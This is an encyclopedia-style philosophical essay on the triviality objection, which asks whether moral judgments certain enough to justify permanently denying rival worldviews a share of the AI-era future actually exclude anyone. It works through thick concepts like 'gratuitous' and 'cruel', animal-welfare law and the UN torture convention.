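# The triviality objection to excluding values on the strength of near-certain moral judgments

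## Sharing the future among rival values, and why exclusion seems to need certainty

The triviality objection is an argument in moral philosophy about which values, if any, should have no part in shaping the long-run future. Some writers on advanced AI expect people, and perhaps other minds, to gain control of far more energy and matter than anyone controls today, and they expect groups with rival values to divide these resources. This raises the question of whether some values should get no share. A cautious answer is to exclude only values that conflict with a moral judgment the people deciding are almost certain of, such as "gratuitous torture is wrong". The objection is that a rule based on such safe judgments would exclude nobody. The argument has no canonical statement, and different authors supply its parts.

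In this debate, a worldview is a set of values that someone holds, or could hold, and would use resources to promote. Examples include classical utilitarianism, a religion, a devotion to untouched wilderness, and whatever goals an AI system may turn out to have. Two worldviews are rivals when their holders would compete for the same resources.

### Why anyone expects a division

The expectation rests on a prediction that moral disagreement will outlast the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies this transition, argues for the prediction at length. It argues that people now widely agree about health, wealth and autonomy because those goods help with nearly any goal. Once technology makes them plentiful, people will spend on what they value for its own sake, and they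 disagree about what that is. For example, someone who values only pleasure might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss, but that life would contain hardly any preferences, so it would have little value to someone who cares about satisfying them.

Even if superintelligent advisers corrected everyone's mistakes of fact and logic, people could still begin moral reflection from different starting points and use different methods. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk: two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought doesn't rule out convergence, and gives the possibility extra weight in planning because it thinks more is at stake if views do converge, but it doesn't count on this happening.

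People can cooperate even when their moral disagreements last. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties hold different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and eats meat, mostly because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will start giving 1 percent of her income. Paul thinks animals have no moral importance, but by changing his diet he gets several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Both think the world has improved. Even opponents can make such trades. Two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of the gun-control debate can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

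Forethought applies the same reasoning to galaxies. Suppose most people want something like a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a small group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the majority got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got every other reachable galaxy, each side would have nearly everything it wanted.

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a cosmos divided along these lines into shells around the Earth. What it calls mundane values, such as raising children, holding weekend parties or caring for a sacred site, need modest amounts of nearby things, and a billionth galaxy adds next to nothing. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, count every place and era equally, so people who hold them lose little by taking the distant regions, where most of the resources are.

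A toy calculation in the essay shows why both sides would accept a division of resources by distance. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic ends and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. The mundane side's satisfaction is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and the exotic side's is *x* + 100*y*, so the mundane side cares a hundred times more about nearby resources than distant ones, and the exotic side the reverse. An even split of everything gives each side 50.5. If the mundane side takes all the nearby resources and the exotic side all the distant ones, each scores 100. Two standard solutions from bargaining theory select that division.

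The essayist puts the chance of such an outcome at only about 5%, the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values carry comparable weight when the division happens, 45% that their holders still want different things by then, and 30% that the arrangement lasts. A messier division would not need all four conditions to hold. The subject has already reached policy writing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a supplement on space governance alongside its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which was the subject of Axios' *First look* (2026).

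Giving rival groups separate regions of space settles their disagreement only if they care mainly about what is near them. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's ideal worlds are a net loss by other people's values. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering, for example, can't be indifferent to a galaxy full of it. The essayist replied that such conflicts are rare among the values humans actually hold, but admitted to having no good answer for some hypothetical cases. Forethought is more pessimistic about worldviews on which value rises in proportion to resources without limit. Two groups with such views may both want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, and have little to offer each other. The problem is more severe for people who think torture in a remote galaxy is as bad as torture next door. Cases like this lead people to consider excluding a worldview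 altogether.

### Denial, conditions and refusal to trade

"Excluding" can mean quite different things. Imagine a sect that asks for a galaxy and intends to torture its dissenters there.

Denying the sect a share means giving it no galaxy, so its members lose the farms, schools and hymns that nobody objected to along with the torture chambers. They also have nothing left to bargain with. Denial requires an authority with power over the whole allocation, because a single unwilling neighbour cannot exclude the sect alone.

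A share with conditions gives the sect most of what it wanted, because it gets its galaxy and lives by its own law except for an enforced ban on torture. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this type, in which settlers govern themselves under a short universal code that an AI system aboard each spacecraft enforces.

Refusing to trade with the sect is a much weaker measure than either. Ord compares every moral trade with a default, which is whatever the parties would do without a deal. If a party judges a bargain morally worse than the default, it turns the bargain down and the default happens. Had Paul said no to Victoria, he would have gone on eating meat and she would have gone on giving her $100. Likewise, if neighbours refuse to deal with the sect, it keeps its galaxy and remains free to torture. They may still have good reason to refuse. Ord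 points out that people make a moral trade because they think it will improve the world, though nothing guarantees that it will. Selling the sect equipment could make matters worse. But refusal needs no authority, anyone can reverse it, and it takes away nothing the sect already has.

Placing conditions on someone's share of the future can be almost the same as denying them a share. If someone mainly wants other people to suffer, a ban on causing suffering removes nearly everything they value in their share. Conditions can also gradually expand. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists ways a society could block off its best futures, including a majority banning activities that it has no particular use for but a minority prizes.

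### How much confidence a permanent exclusion needs

The demand for near-certainty belongs to outright denial, and a little arithmetic shows where it comes from. Let *p* be the credence, between 0 and 1, that a worldview is abhorrent. Let *H* be the harm that denial avoids if it is, and *L* the loss that denial causes if it isn't. The expected benefit of denial is *pH* and its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Denial pays when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

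*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

The formula doesn't require certainty. If the harm avoided would be four times the loss risked, any credence above 20% is enough to justify exclusion. The required credence rises only when *L* grows faster than *H*, which permanence can cause but doesn't always.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future lasts 100 centuries. The sect would do 4 units of harm per century if it is abhorrent, and its life in the galaxy would be worth 1 unit per century if it is decent. The table compares four decisions the authorities might face.

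| Decision | *H* | *L* | Credence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the sect out for one century, or let it in for one century | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Keep it out forever, or let it in and expel it after a century if it proves abhorrent | 4 | 100 | 96% |
| Keep it out forever, or let it in forever | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Keep it out forever, or let it in forever under conditions that stop 95% of the harm | 20 | 100 | 83% |

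The jump from 20% to 96% is what people have in mind when they say that an irreversible exclusion needs near-certainty. A mistaken ban now loses a hundred centuries of a decent society, while a mistaken admission causes one century of harm before someone corrects it. If the future lasts a million centuries, the same comparison justifies a ban only when the doubt is below about four parts in a million.

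The bar falls back to 20% when admission is permanent too, which is the best reply to anyone who thinks exclusion obviously requires certainty. Admission might well be permanent. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought notes that news of a wrong done in one galaxy could take millions of years to reach its neighbours, when punishment would hardly be a remedy. Permanence then makes both errors worse by the same factor. A person who thinks bads weigh far more heavily than goods would also set *H* much higher than the value used here, and would exclude on weaker evidence. If one century of the sect's torture outweighed a hundred centuries of its decent life, a credence below one half would be enough to exclude it.

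Attaching conditions to a sect's share raises the credence needed for denial again. Where someone can enforce a ban on torture, *H* shrinks to the harm that enforcement fails to prevent. On the invented numbers, that is 20 units out of 400, and the credence needed rises to 83%. Perfect enforcement would reduce *H* to zero, and then only certainty would justify taking away the rest of the sect's share. This generously assumes that the conditions would not burden a decent sect. So the case for requiring near-certainty is strongest where the authorities could supervise a sect they admit, or reverse its admission, but could not reverse a denial.

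Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives two reasons to think that *L* is enormous in reality. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and advanced AI could make commitments about them binding indefinitely. The excluded worldview might also be the correct one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if there are objective moral truths, the right ethical view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. If so, strangeness is poor evidence against a worldview, and a wrongful exclusion could lose most of the value the future could have had.

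One way to avoid the problem is to postpone permanent decisions. Forethought recommends laws that lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and it gives the use of space resources as a matter that nobody is yet wise enough to decide. A temporary ban requires only modest confidence (see the first row of the table). But anyone who wants to exclude a worldview permanently, and who accepts that *L* is vast, needs a moral judgment that warrants a credence close to 1.

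### The objection

Such a judgment would serve as an exclusion criterion, so any worldview that conflicts with it would get no share. "Gratuitous torture is wrong" is a natural candidate because hardly anyone doubts it. According to the triviality objection, this certainty comes from the meaning of "gratuitous", which is roughly "without good reason". Whoever agrees that an act of torture was gratuitous has already agreed that nothing justified it, and therefore that it was wrong. A person can accept the judgment while torturing people every day. The sect in the example would accept it and say that its own torture has a purpose, such as saving the dissenters' souls, and so isn't gratuitous. If every rival worldview can accept the judgment in this way, it excludes none of them, however certain it is. Dropping the adjective gives "torture is wrong", which does conflict with what the sect believes.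 But many people who hate torture hesitate over an absolute ban when they imagine a bomb about to go off, and their confidence drops below what a permanent exclusion requires. The objector concludes that the judgments certain enough to justify exclusion exclude nobody, and that the ones that would exclude somebody are not certain enough. Some philosophers dispute this, notably Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who hold that some moral judgments, which they call moral fixed points, are both beyond serious doubt and substantive.

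## Words that already contain the verdict

Some words already imply a moral judgment. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that virtue usually lies between too much and too little, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. He makes an exception for adultery, theft and murder, because their names already imply that they are bad. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the right amount of adultery would be, or whether someone could commit it well by choosing the right woman, moment and manner.

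"Adultery" has a plain factual meaning, roughly sex between a married person and someone other than their spouse. A couple with an open marriage can agree that the description fits them and deny that they do anything wrong. It is hard to do the same with "murder". A soldier who believes he killed rightly will say that it wasn't murder. So people who disagree sharply about which killings are permissible can all agree that murder is wrong. The triviality objection depends on words that work like "murder", and "gratuitous" is such a word in at least one of its meanings.

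### Three meanings of "gratuitous"

Someone who calls an act of torture gratuitous may mean that it lacked adequate justification, that it served no purpose, or that the torturer did it for amusement or out of spite. "Gratuitous torture is wrong" is a different judgment in each case.

If the judgment is that torture without adequate justification is wrong, the objector is right that it is very nearly a tautology. Even a slave-owner who thinks that a slave's pain counts for nothing can accept it. "Adequate" means as much as the act requires, and he thinks torturing a slave requires none, so he believes he has never tortured a slave without adequate justification. The judgment therefore doesn't imply that torture, unlike whistling in the street, needs a justification.

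If it means torture that serves no purpose, the phrase contains no moral term, and an observer could check the claim by finding out what the torturer wanted. But torturers nearly always want something, such as a confession, obedience, revenge or pleasure. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) makes purpose part of its definition, and its examples include extracting information, punishing and intimidating, so pain inflicted for no reason might not count as torture under the treaty. A slightly wider meaning also covers pain beyond what the purpose required, as when an interrogator continues after the prisoner has told him everything. His superiors could condemn that as a waste of effort without changing their aims.

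The judgment has real content when it is about torture for amusement or spite, because whether someone acted for fun is a fact about motive. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer the public's questions, gives the familiar argument that no such fact entails a moral conclusion, since there is a logical gap between saying that one finds torture for pleasure revolting and saying that it is wrong. Yet hardly any moral judgment is more secure. An essay in Boston Review uses boiling babies for fun as its example of something everyone knows is wrong, and contrasts it with boiling lobsters, about which reasonable people may disagree.

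So at least one judgment of this type is both near-certain and substantive, but it rules out little. It conflicts only with worldviews that approve of tormenting people for fun or out of malice. The sect imagined earlier, which tortures its dissenters to save their souls, could accept it, and so could a secret police force that tortures for information.

People who propose the judgment as an exclusion criterion can switch between these meanings without noticing. They are certain of it because they hear "without adequate justification", and they expect it to exclude someone because they picture a sadist. Neither meaning excludes inquisitors, whom they may also hope to exclude.

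### Description and condemnation in words like "cruel"

"Cruelty is wrong" looks more promising as a criterion, because "cruel" plainly describes something. Tax fraud, for example, is bad but not cruel. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for those that both describe and evaluate, and "thin concepts" for those such as "wrong" and "bad". Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept". Scanlon quotes his examples, which include "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude", and his account of what they have in common. On that account, the way the world is determines whether they apply, and if they do, someone often has a reason to act. What "cruelty is wrong" means depends on how the description and the condemnation in "cruel" fit together, which philosophers have debated since the 1950s.

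R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that the factual and evaluative parts of a moral judgment can be separated. He treated a moral argument as a syllogism, in which a general principle ("stealing is wrong") and a factual premise ("this is stealing") together yield a verdict. *The Language of Morals* (Hare 1952) requires that people be able to test the factual premise without making any evaluation. That leaves all the evaluation in the principle, which an opponent may deny.

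In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot attacks this picture with a deliberately modest word, "rude". She proposes that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Whether it does so is a matter of fact, and she argues that nobody who admits the fact and is willing to discuss rudeness at all can deny that the behaviour is rude. A man who calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though he doesn't think this offends anybody, is misusing the word rather than expressing an unusual opinion about rudeness. He is like someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay and offers as evidence that the thing has four wooden legs and a hard back. But calling behaviour rude also condemns it, so Foot has reached an evaluative conclusion from a factual premise without relying on a separate principle that an opponent could reject.

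Foot believed that harm and benefit govern moral words much as offence governs "rude". Hare had described a man who just thinks that torture is permissible. Foot asked how this man would answer the objection that torture does harm. If he says that pain is good for people in the long run, he has to show the benefits, and he can't decide for himself what counts as a benefit. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) draw on Foot in *The moral fixed points* to argue that some substantive moral propositions are conceptual truths.

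If "cruel" works like "rude", then "cruelty is wrong" is about as safe as a moral judgment can be, because whatever makes an act cruel already counts against it. But the judgment still might not exclude anyone. Foot allows that a person may reject the whole practice of judging people polite or rude, and says that arguments with him about etiquette would never begin. A sect could likewise decline to talk about cruelty. Foot also grants that a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate, which suggests that a cruel act is only pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations may outweigh its wrongness. Foot's rules restrict the reasons people may offer more than the conclusions they may reach. Foot accepts Nietzsche as a moralist, even though he said he wanted to increase suffering, because he defended this by appealing to strength and individuality. A sect that appeals to salvation would presumably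 qualify too.

Hare replied by applying Foot's inference to racial and ethnic slurs, words whose values his readers would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a survey by Pekka Väyrynen, makes the same point with "lewd". Suppose the meaning of the word guarantees that any overt sexual display is lewd, and that anything lewd is bad in a way. Then anyone who notices an overt sexual display must disapprove of it, but people can plainly notice one and not mind. At most, they have to admit that the display is lewd in some neutral sense. Hare thought the same was true of "rude", and it would be true of "cruel". "Cruelty is wrong" then combines a description, perhaps the deliberate infliction of suffering, with a principle that condemns whatever fits it. An inquisitor can admit that the description fits what he does and reject the principle. The judgment then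 does conflict with his worldview, but its certainty can't come from the meaning of the word. If we count the condemnation as part of the meaning, he'll deny that he is cruel.

Williams doubted that anyone could make this separation, and he drew on an argument by John McDowell. Roughly, if "lewd" were a neutral description plus a dose of disapproval, an outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases without any feel for the sexual morality behind it. It seems that no outsider could, so no neutral description picks out exactly the things that insiders call lewd. "Cruel" seems just as hard to split into description and disapproval. A beating, a practical joke and a week of silence can all be cruel, and it's hard to say what they share without using the word again.

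On this view, nobody could translate a criterion containing "cruel" into neutral terms for rivals, and only people who more or less shared the outlook could apply it. Williams also thought that societies differ in the thick concepts they have. Members of a society without our concept of cruelty would never have had the thought that cruelty is wrong, so they would not be denying it.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider will fail but still keep description and evaluation apart, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their 2009 analysis. They suggest that some thick words, such as "distributively just", mean that a thing is good or bad because of features of a certain general type, without specifying the features. Applied to cruelty, this would mean that a cruel act is bad because of something about the way it causes suffering. The outsider fails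 because he doesn't know which features the insiders have in mind. This is the kind of meaning the triviality objection requires, since everybody would have to agree that cruelty is bad, and people with different worldviews would fill in the features to suit their own.

Väyrynen has defended the more radical position that the condemnation is no part of what "cruel" means. In *Thick Concepts and Variability*, Väyrynen (2011) takes the descriptive side of "cruel" to be, roughly, taking enjoyment in making others suffer, and imagines a bully who fails to see the point his victims' angry parents are making when they call bullying cruel. On the standard account, the bully does not fully understand the word, while on the alternative he may understand it perfectly well and have a moral failing. The paper leaves the choice open, but Väyrynen adopted the alternative in a book two years later. On this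 view, listeners infer the condemnation because they know that people who use the word generally disapprove of what it describes.

The linguistic evidence is mixed. Calling an act cruel and then adding that it isn't bad in any way sounds contradictory, which suggests that badness is part of the word's meaning. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* discusses the test sentence "Tom is cruel, but he is not bad", and a 2021 experiment by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found that ordinary speakers also resist such direct denials. But someone who rejects traditional sexual morality is equally reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, and to ask whether she is. If approval were simply part of what a speaker asserts by calling Isolde chaste, the question and the denial should not convey it. People can also drop the evaluation indirectly, for instance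 by complaining that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hoping that next year's will be. Defenders of the standard account have answers to these examples, though some need more than one explanation to cover them all.

If Väyrynen is right, a person could understand every word of "cruelty is wrong" and deny it, so the judgment would have the content an exclusion criterion needs. But if cruelty requires enjoyment, an inquisitor who weeps while torturing someone isn't cruel, and the judgment excludes about as few worldviews as the ban on torture for fun does. The word also doesn't rule out openly endorsing harsh treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, someone who thinks international terrorism merits "focused brutality" may be morally misguided but isn't necessarily confused.

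### Replacing the word

We can test how much of our certainty depends on a word by replacing it with a description that the accused would accept and checking whether we are still certain. This substitution test doesn't require a settled theory of thick concepts. It draws partly on Hare's demand for factual premises that people can check without evaluating anything.

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), does something similar with human sacrifice. People whose culture has no such practice don't understand the ritual as its participants do. For Williams, their horror still doesn't rest on a misunderstanding, because they can describe the ritual as the deliberate killing of a captive. The priests could hardly dispute that description. Williams's doubts about neutral translation don't undermine the test, because it needs a neutral description of only one practice, while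 a neutral equivalent of "cruel" would have to cover every cruel thing.

The accused has to accept the description as true, but doesn't get to choose it. "Sending a messenger to the gods" is as loaded in the priests' favour as "murder" is against them. The description should include any fact that either side thinks important, and it can include the reasons of the accused as beliefs. It might then be "the deliberate killing of a captive by people who believe the harvest depends on it".

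"Murder" does badly on the test. "It is wrong to kill a person deliberately" is much less certain than "murder is wrong", since soldiers, executioners and people defending themselves all kill deliberately. Specifying that the victim is innocent doesn't remove the disagreement, because a judge who sends a heretic to the stake doesn't think the heretic is innocent. We could check whether the victim has broken a law, but then the answer would depend on whoever writes the laws. Even where nobody disputes the victim's innocence, the Boston Review essay counts killing one innocent person to save five among the controversial cases. Williams observes that every ethical life restrains killing, injury and lying, but in very different forms. Philosophers still dispute whether any certainty in this area is universal. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, lists several who think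 that moral certainties are always local to a culture and a period.

The result for "cruel" depends on the case. A Victorian schoolmaster would deny being cruel, but might readily agree that he caned a boy until the boy bled, to improve the boy's character. Most people today would still condemn him with some confidence. But they would be relying on evidence about whether beatings improve anyone, and on a view about what adults may do to a child for the child's own good. Few would be as sure of all that as they are that cruelty is wrong.

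For "gratuitous", go back to the sect. Its members would agree that they caused a dissenter severe pain for three days, in the belief that this would save him from eternal torment. Confidence that they acted wrongly holds up rather well here, mostly because people are confident that the belief is false. Suppose, to invent some figures, that someone gives the belief a 3% chance of being true, is certain that the torture is wrong if it is false, and is evenly divided if it is true. The credence that the sect acted wrongly is then

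0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985

or 98.5%. That clears the 96% bar from the earlier example of a future lasting 100 centuries, but falls far short of the bar for a million centuries. When the torturer did it for fun, there is no belief about the afterlife to allow for, and the certainty survives the substitution almost intact.

### "Unnecessary" and "lawful"

In England and Wales, the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence to cause an animal in human care to suffer unnecessarily if the person knew, or ought to have known, that suffering was likely. A vegan and a poultry farmer can both endorse this law. In 2009 the courts found 896 people guilty of causing unnecessary suffering, according to a report by Defra (2010), the government department responsible for farming and animal welfare. These convictions might seem to show that verdict-laden words like "unnecessary" do exclude some people,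 but it is still lawful to raise many thousands of chickens in a single shed.

The Act lists considerations for deciding whether suffering is unnecessary. Courts look at whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether the conduct complied with the relevant legislation, licence or code of practice, and whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose and the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. They also ask whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have behaved that way. The government's explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* give the example of a horse that suffers during riot control, where a court may well find the suffering necessary to protect people or property. The notes add that causing suffering that is inevitable when complying with regulations, a licence or a code would not normally be an offence.

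Ministers write those regulations under the same Act. A-LAW's *One Billion Crimes* (2024), by a British association of animal-welfare lawyers, calls the offences skeletal and relies on the regulations for the detail. A second offence, failing to meet an animal's needs, works the same way. The keeper must meet those needs only as far as good practice requires, and the court takes account of any lawful purpose for which the keeper has the animal. So a court trying a farmer is unlikely to decide the case by asking whether anybody needs cheap chicken. It will mostly want to know whether the birds suffered more than the approved way of farming them involves. Like the complaint that the interrogator carried on too long, this doesn't challenge the purpose of the enterprise.

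The 896 convictions therefore depended on Parliament, ministers and judges, who had defined "unnecessary" clearly enough for a court to apply it. A rule that denied a share of the future to anyone who practises gratuitous torture would need a similar body to define "gratuitous", and rivals who had all agreed to the rule would then fight over who sat on that body. Without one, each rival would decide for itself whether its own conduct counted as gratuitous.

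Article 1 of the United Nations Convention against Torture lists the purposes that torturers give, rather than relying on a word like "gratuitous", and Article 2 forbids states to invoke war, political instability or any other public emergency as a justification. A government that tortures suspects for information can't endorse these articles and then claim to be an exception, as the sect can with "gratuitous torture is wrong". The Convention is stricter than some moral philosophers, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* allows that even an inherently wrong act might be justified in extreme circumstances.

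But Article 1 leaves out pain that arises only from "lawful sanctions". If "lawful" means lawful under a state's own statutes, a government can exclude flogging from the definition of torture by making it a legal punishment. Some states have invoked the clause to defend corporal punishment. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, replies that the clause can't justify it, because international law prohibits corporal punishment whatever domestic law permits. Both sides accept the text of Article 1 but disagree about whether a national legislature or international law decides which sanctions are lawful.

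## The objection, premise by premise

Written as a numbered argument, the objection is short.

1. The authorities may permanently deny a worldview a share of the future only if a near-certain moral judgment excludes it.
2. A judgment excludes a worldview only if the worldview conflicts with it.
3. A moral judgment becomes near-certain only when its wording ensures that no real rival's values conflict with it.
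4. So no near-certain moral judgment excludes a real rival.

The argument is valid. Premise 3 implies that no real rival conflicts with any near-certain judgment, and premise 2 then implies that no such judgment excludes a real rival. Premise 1 isn't needed to reach line 4, but the two together imply that the authorities may never permanently exclude a real rival. Someone who rejects premise 1 because they think a credence of 80% is enough can accept line 4 and go on excluding people.

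Premise 1 is an ethical claim about how sure people must be before they act. Premise 2 follows from the definition of an exclusion criterion, once we settle what "conflicts" means. Premise 3 is a generalisation about all moral judgments, so one counterexample would refute it. The relevant evidence concerns what people value and how our confidence changes when we make a judgment precise.

### How sure the authorities must be

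By the earlier calculation, the authorities need near-certainty mainly when they could reverse an admission but not a denial. That calculation is a simple case of moral hedging. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) describes a person who hedges as weighing the reasons given by every moral theory she thinks might be true, according to how likely each theory is and how strong its reasons are. She has no fixed credence above which exclusion becomes permissible. If the harm were great enough and the loss small enough, she might exclude a sect that she thought was probably harmless. For her, premise 1 holds only when the stakes are of a particular kind.

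Harman (2015) raises a different challenge in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, arguing that hedging is a mistake. Suppose you believe you are morally required to do something minor, but you have a small credence that it is deeply wrong. Hedgers say you should not risk it. Harman replies that if the act is in fact required, you should do it despite your doubts, because otherwise holding a false moral view would excuse people who act on it.

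This suggests that authorities dividing resources should exclude whichever worldviews really are abhorrent, however uncertain their own judgment is. That may be true, but rivals can't use it as a shared rule, because a sect that tortures dissenters could follow the same advice and exclude its critics. People who must choose a procedure before they agree about morality need something like a required level of confidence, so premise 1 is more plausible as a rule for institutions than as a general truth about right action.

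### What it takes to conflict with a judgment

The sect accepts that gratuitous torture is wrong, but most outsiders think it tortures gratuitously. If the authorities apply that judgment as they understand it, the sect conflicts with it, and the exclusion is no longer trivial. But the authorities are then also relying on a second judgment, that saving souls doesn't justify this torture, and they can't be more confident in the exclusion than in that one. The certainty that gratuitous torture is wrong doesn't carry over to the second judgment.

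We can say that a worldview conflicts with a judgment when its holders, acting on their values in circumstances they could expect to face, would do something they would have to admit the judgment condemns. This definition covers conduct as well as opinion, so a mind that had no moral views and wanted only to fill space with machinery would still conflict with an absolute ban on torture if it tortured people whenever that was useful.

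Now let *W* be the set of rival worldviews, meaning those with real or foreseeable holders who would compete for a share. The excluding content of a judgment *J* is the set

*E*(*J*) = {*w* in *W* : *w* conflicts with *J*}

A moral judgment *J* is trivial for exclusion when *E*(*J*) is empty. Premise 3 is therefore that *E*(*J*) is empty for every near-certain moral judgment *J*.

The definition adapts an idea from the philosophy of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel defined the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is false, so a sentence that rules out more possibilities has more content. Their *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) uses the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female, and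 young or old. There are 64 possible results. "The first person is female" rules out 32 of them, and "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" rules out 60. The tautology "The first is either male or not male" is certain but rules out none, so it has no content.

If one sentence entails another, it carries all the other's information and possibly more. The same holds for excluding content. "Torture is always wrong" condemns everything that "torture for pleasure is wrong" condemns, so any worldview that conflicts with the narrower judgment also conflicts with the wider one. But a judgment isn't better just because it excludes more. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had to accept that a self-contradiction, which is false in all 64 cases, has more content than any other sentence, and they remarked that it is "too informative to be true". Likewise, nobody should believe a judgment that condemns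 every possible act, even though it would exclude every rival.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's definition counts possibilities, while *E*(*J*) counts worldviews that somebody holds or foreseeably will. A judgment can therefore have plenty of content in their sense and still exclude none of these worldviews. *Moral Certainty* (1994), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, opens with teenagers who throw large rocks through the windshields of passing cars, and cabdrivers who cut off ambulances on their way to hospital. Readers are certain that these acts are wrong, and no word in the descriptions implies that they are. But no known worldview recommends throwing rocks at cars, so the judgment that this is wrong has no excluding content.

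The example counts against part of premise 3, since here the certainty doesn't come from the wording. The objector can give that part up, because line 4 requires only that near-certain judgments conflict with no real rival, whether through their wording or through universal agreement. The reason still matters in the long run. If a judgment excludes nobody only because everybody agrees, it would start to exclude people as soon as a group with different values appeared, which could never happen with a judgment that excludes nobody because of its meaning.

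### Four worldviews and three judgments

The table applies the definition to four imaginary rivals. The utilitarian wants the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone's equally. The retributivist believes some wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever and would use resources to make sure they do. The sadist wants to hurt people for enjoyment and sees nothing wrong with it. The sacrificer thinks the harvest depends on killing captives, and kills them quickly. "Gratuitous" here means "without adequate justification". The credences are invented to show how the argument runs.

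| | "Gratuitous torture is wrong" | "Torture purely for the torturer's pleasure is wrong" | "Torture is always wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | No conflict: any torture would have to prevent something worse | No conflict, unless the pleasure could exceed the pain | Conflict: would torture to prevent a disaster |
| Retributivist | No conflict: the victims deserve it | No conflict: the aim is justice | Conflict |
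| Sadist | No conflict: thinks enjoyment is justification enough | Conflict | Conflict |
| Sacrificer | No conflict: thinks the harvest requires the killing | No conflict | No conflict: the killing is quick |
| Excluding content | Empty | The sadist | The utilitarian, the retributivist and the sadist |
| Illustrative credence | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 70% |

On these figures, the judgment about gratuitous torture meets any reasonable standard of certainty but excludes none of the four. The absolute ban excludes three, but falls far below the 96% needed for a permanent exclusion in the earlier example. The judgment about pleasure clears 96% and excludes the sadist, but its doubt of one in a thousand is far above the limit of about four in a million in the million-century example. If the sadist is a real rival, with actual or foreseeable followers who would claim resources, the judgment about pleasure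 is a counterexample to premise 3. If not, the sadist drops out of *W* and the middle column is empty too.

The 70% reflects the doubt that a hidden bomb raises about an absolute ban. *Heaven*, a UCLA Law Review essay on absolute wrongs, reports that "sober, thoughtful, humane individuals" objected to an absolute position against torture. They asked about a captured terrorist who knows where in Chicago an atomic bomb on a delayed fuse is hidden. The essay's author was troubled to recall writing in 1978 that it seems fanatical to insist on an absolute judgment against killing an innocent person when the killing may save a whole nation.

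The absolute ban on torture also excludes utilitarians, because they would torture someone to stop the bomb. Few who propose an exclusion criterion have utilitarians in mind. The ban doesn't exclude the sacrificer, since a quick killing isn't torture. The retributivist might also avoid exclusion by denying that deserved punishment counts as torture, much as some governments rely on the "lawful sanctions" clause in the Convention against Torture. Making a judgment stronger can only add worldviews to the excluded set, but these may not be the ones its proposers wanted to exclude.

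On a strict reading, even the judgment about pleasure conflicts with utilitarianism. In ordinary life a torturer's enjoyment never comes close to outweighing the victim's agony, so a utilitarian condemns torture for fun as firmly as anyone. But suppose advanced technology could produce a mind that enjoyed cruelty more intensely than any victim could suffer. A consistent classical utilitarian would have to let it torture, which for many people is a reason to reject classical utilitarianism. If such minds are foreseeable, the judgment excludes a large and respectable school of thought along with the sadist, unless its proposers weaken it to say that torture for pleasure is only pro tanto wrong. Even then, a classical utilitarian might accept it only because the victim's pain always counts against the act.

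### Near-certain and widely rejected

Across the table, from left to right, the credence falls as the excluding content grows. It's tempting to think that logic requires this, and part of it does. If a claim *A* entails a claim *B*, then *B* is true whenever *A* is, and perhaps in some other cases as well:

*P*(*B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* and not *A*) ≥ *P*(*A*)

So a stronger claim is never more probable than a weaker one that it entails. "Torture is always wrong" entails each of the others, so nobody should be more confident of it than of them. But the theorem doesn't require confidence to fall by any particular amount. A judgment could exclude the values of half of humanity and still have a credence of 99.99%. Probability theory does not link the deciders' credence in a judgment to its excluding content, which depends on what their rivals value.

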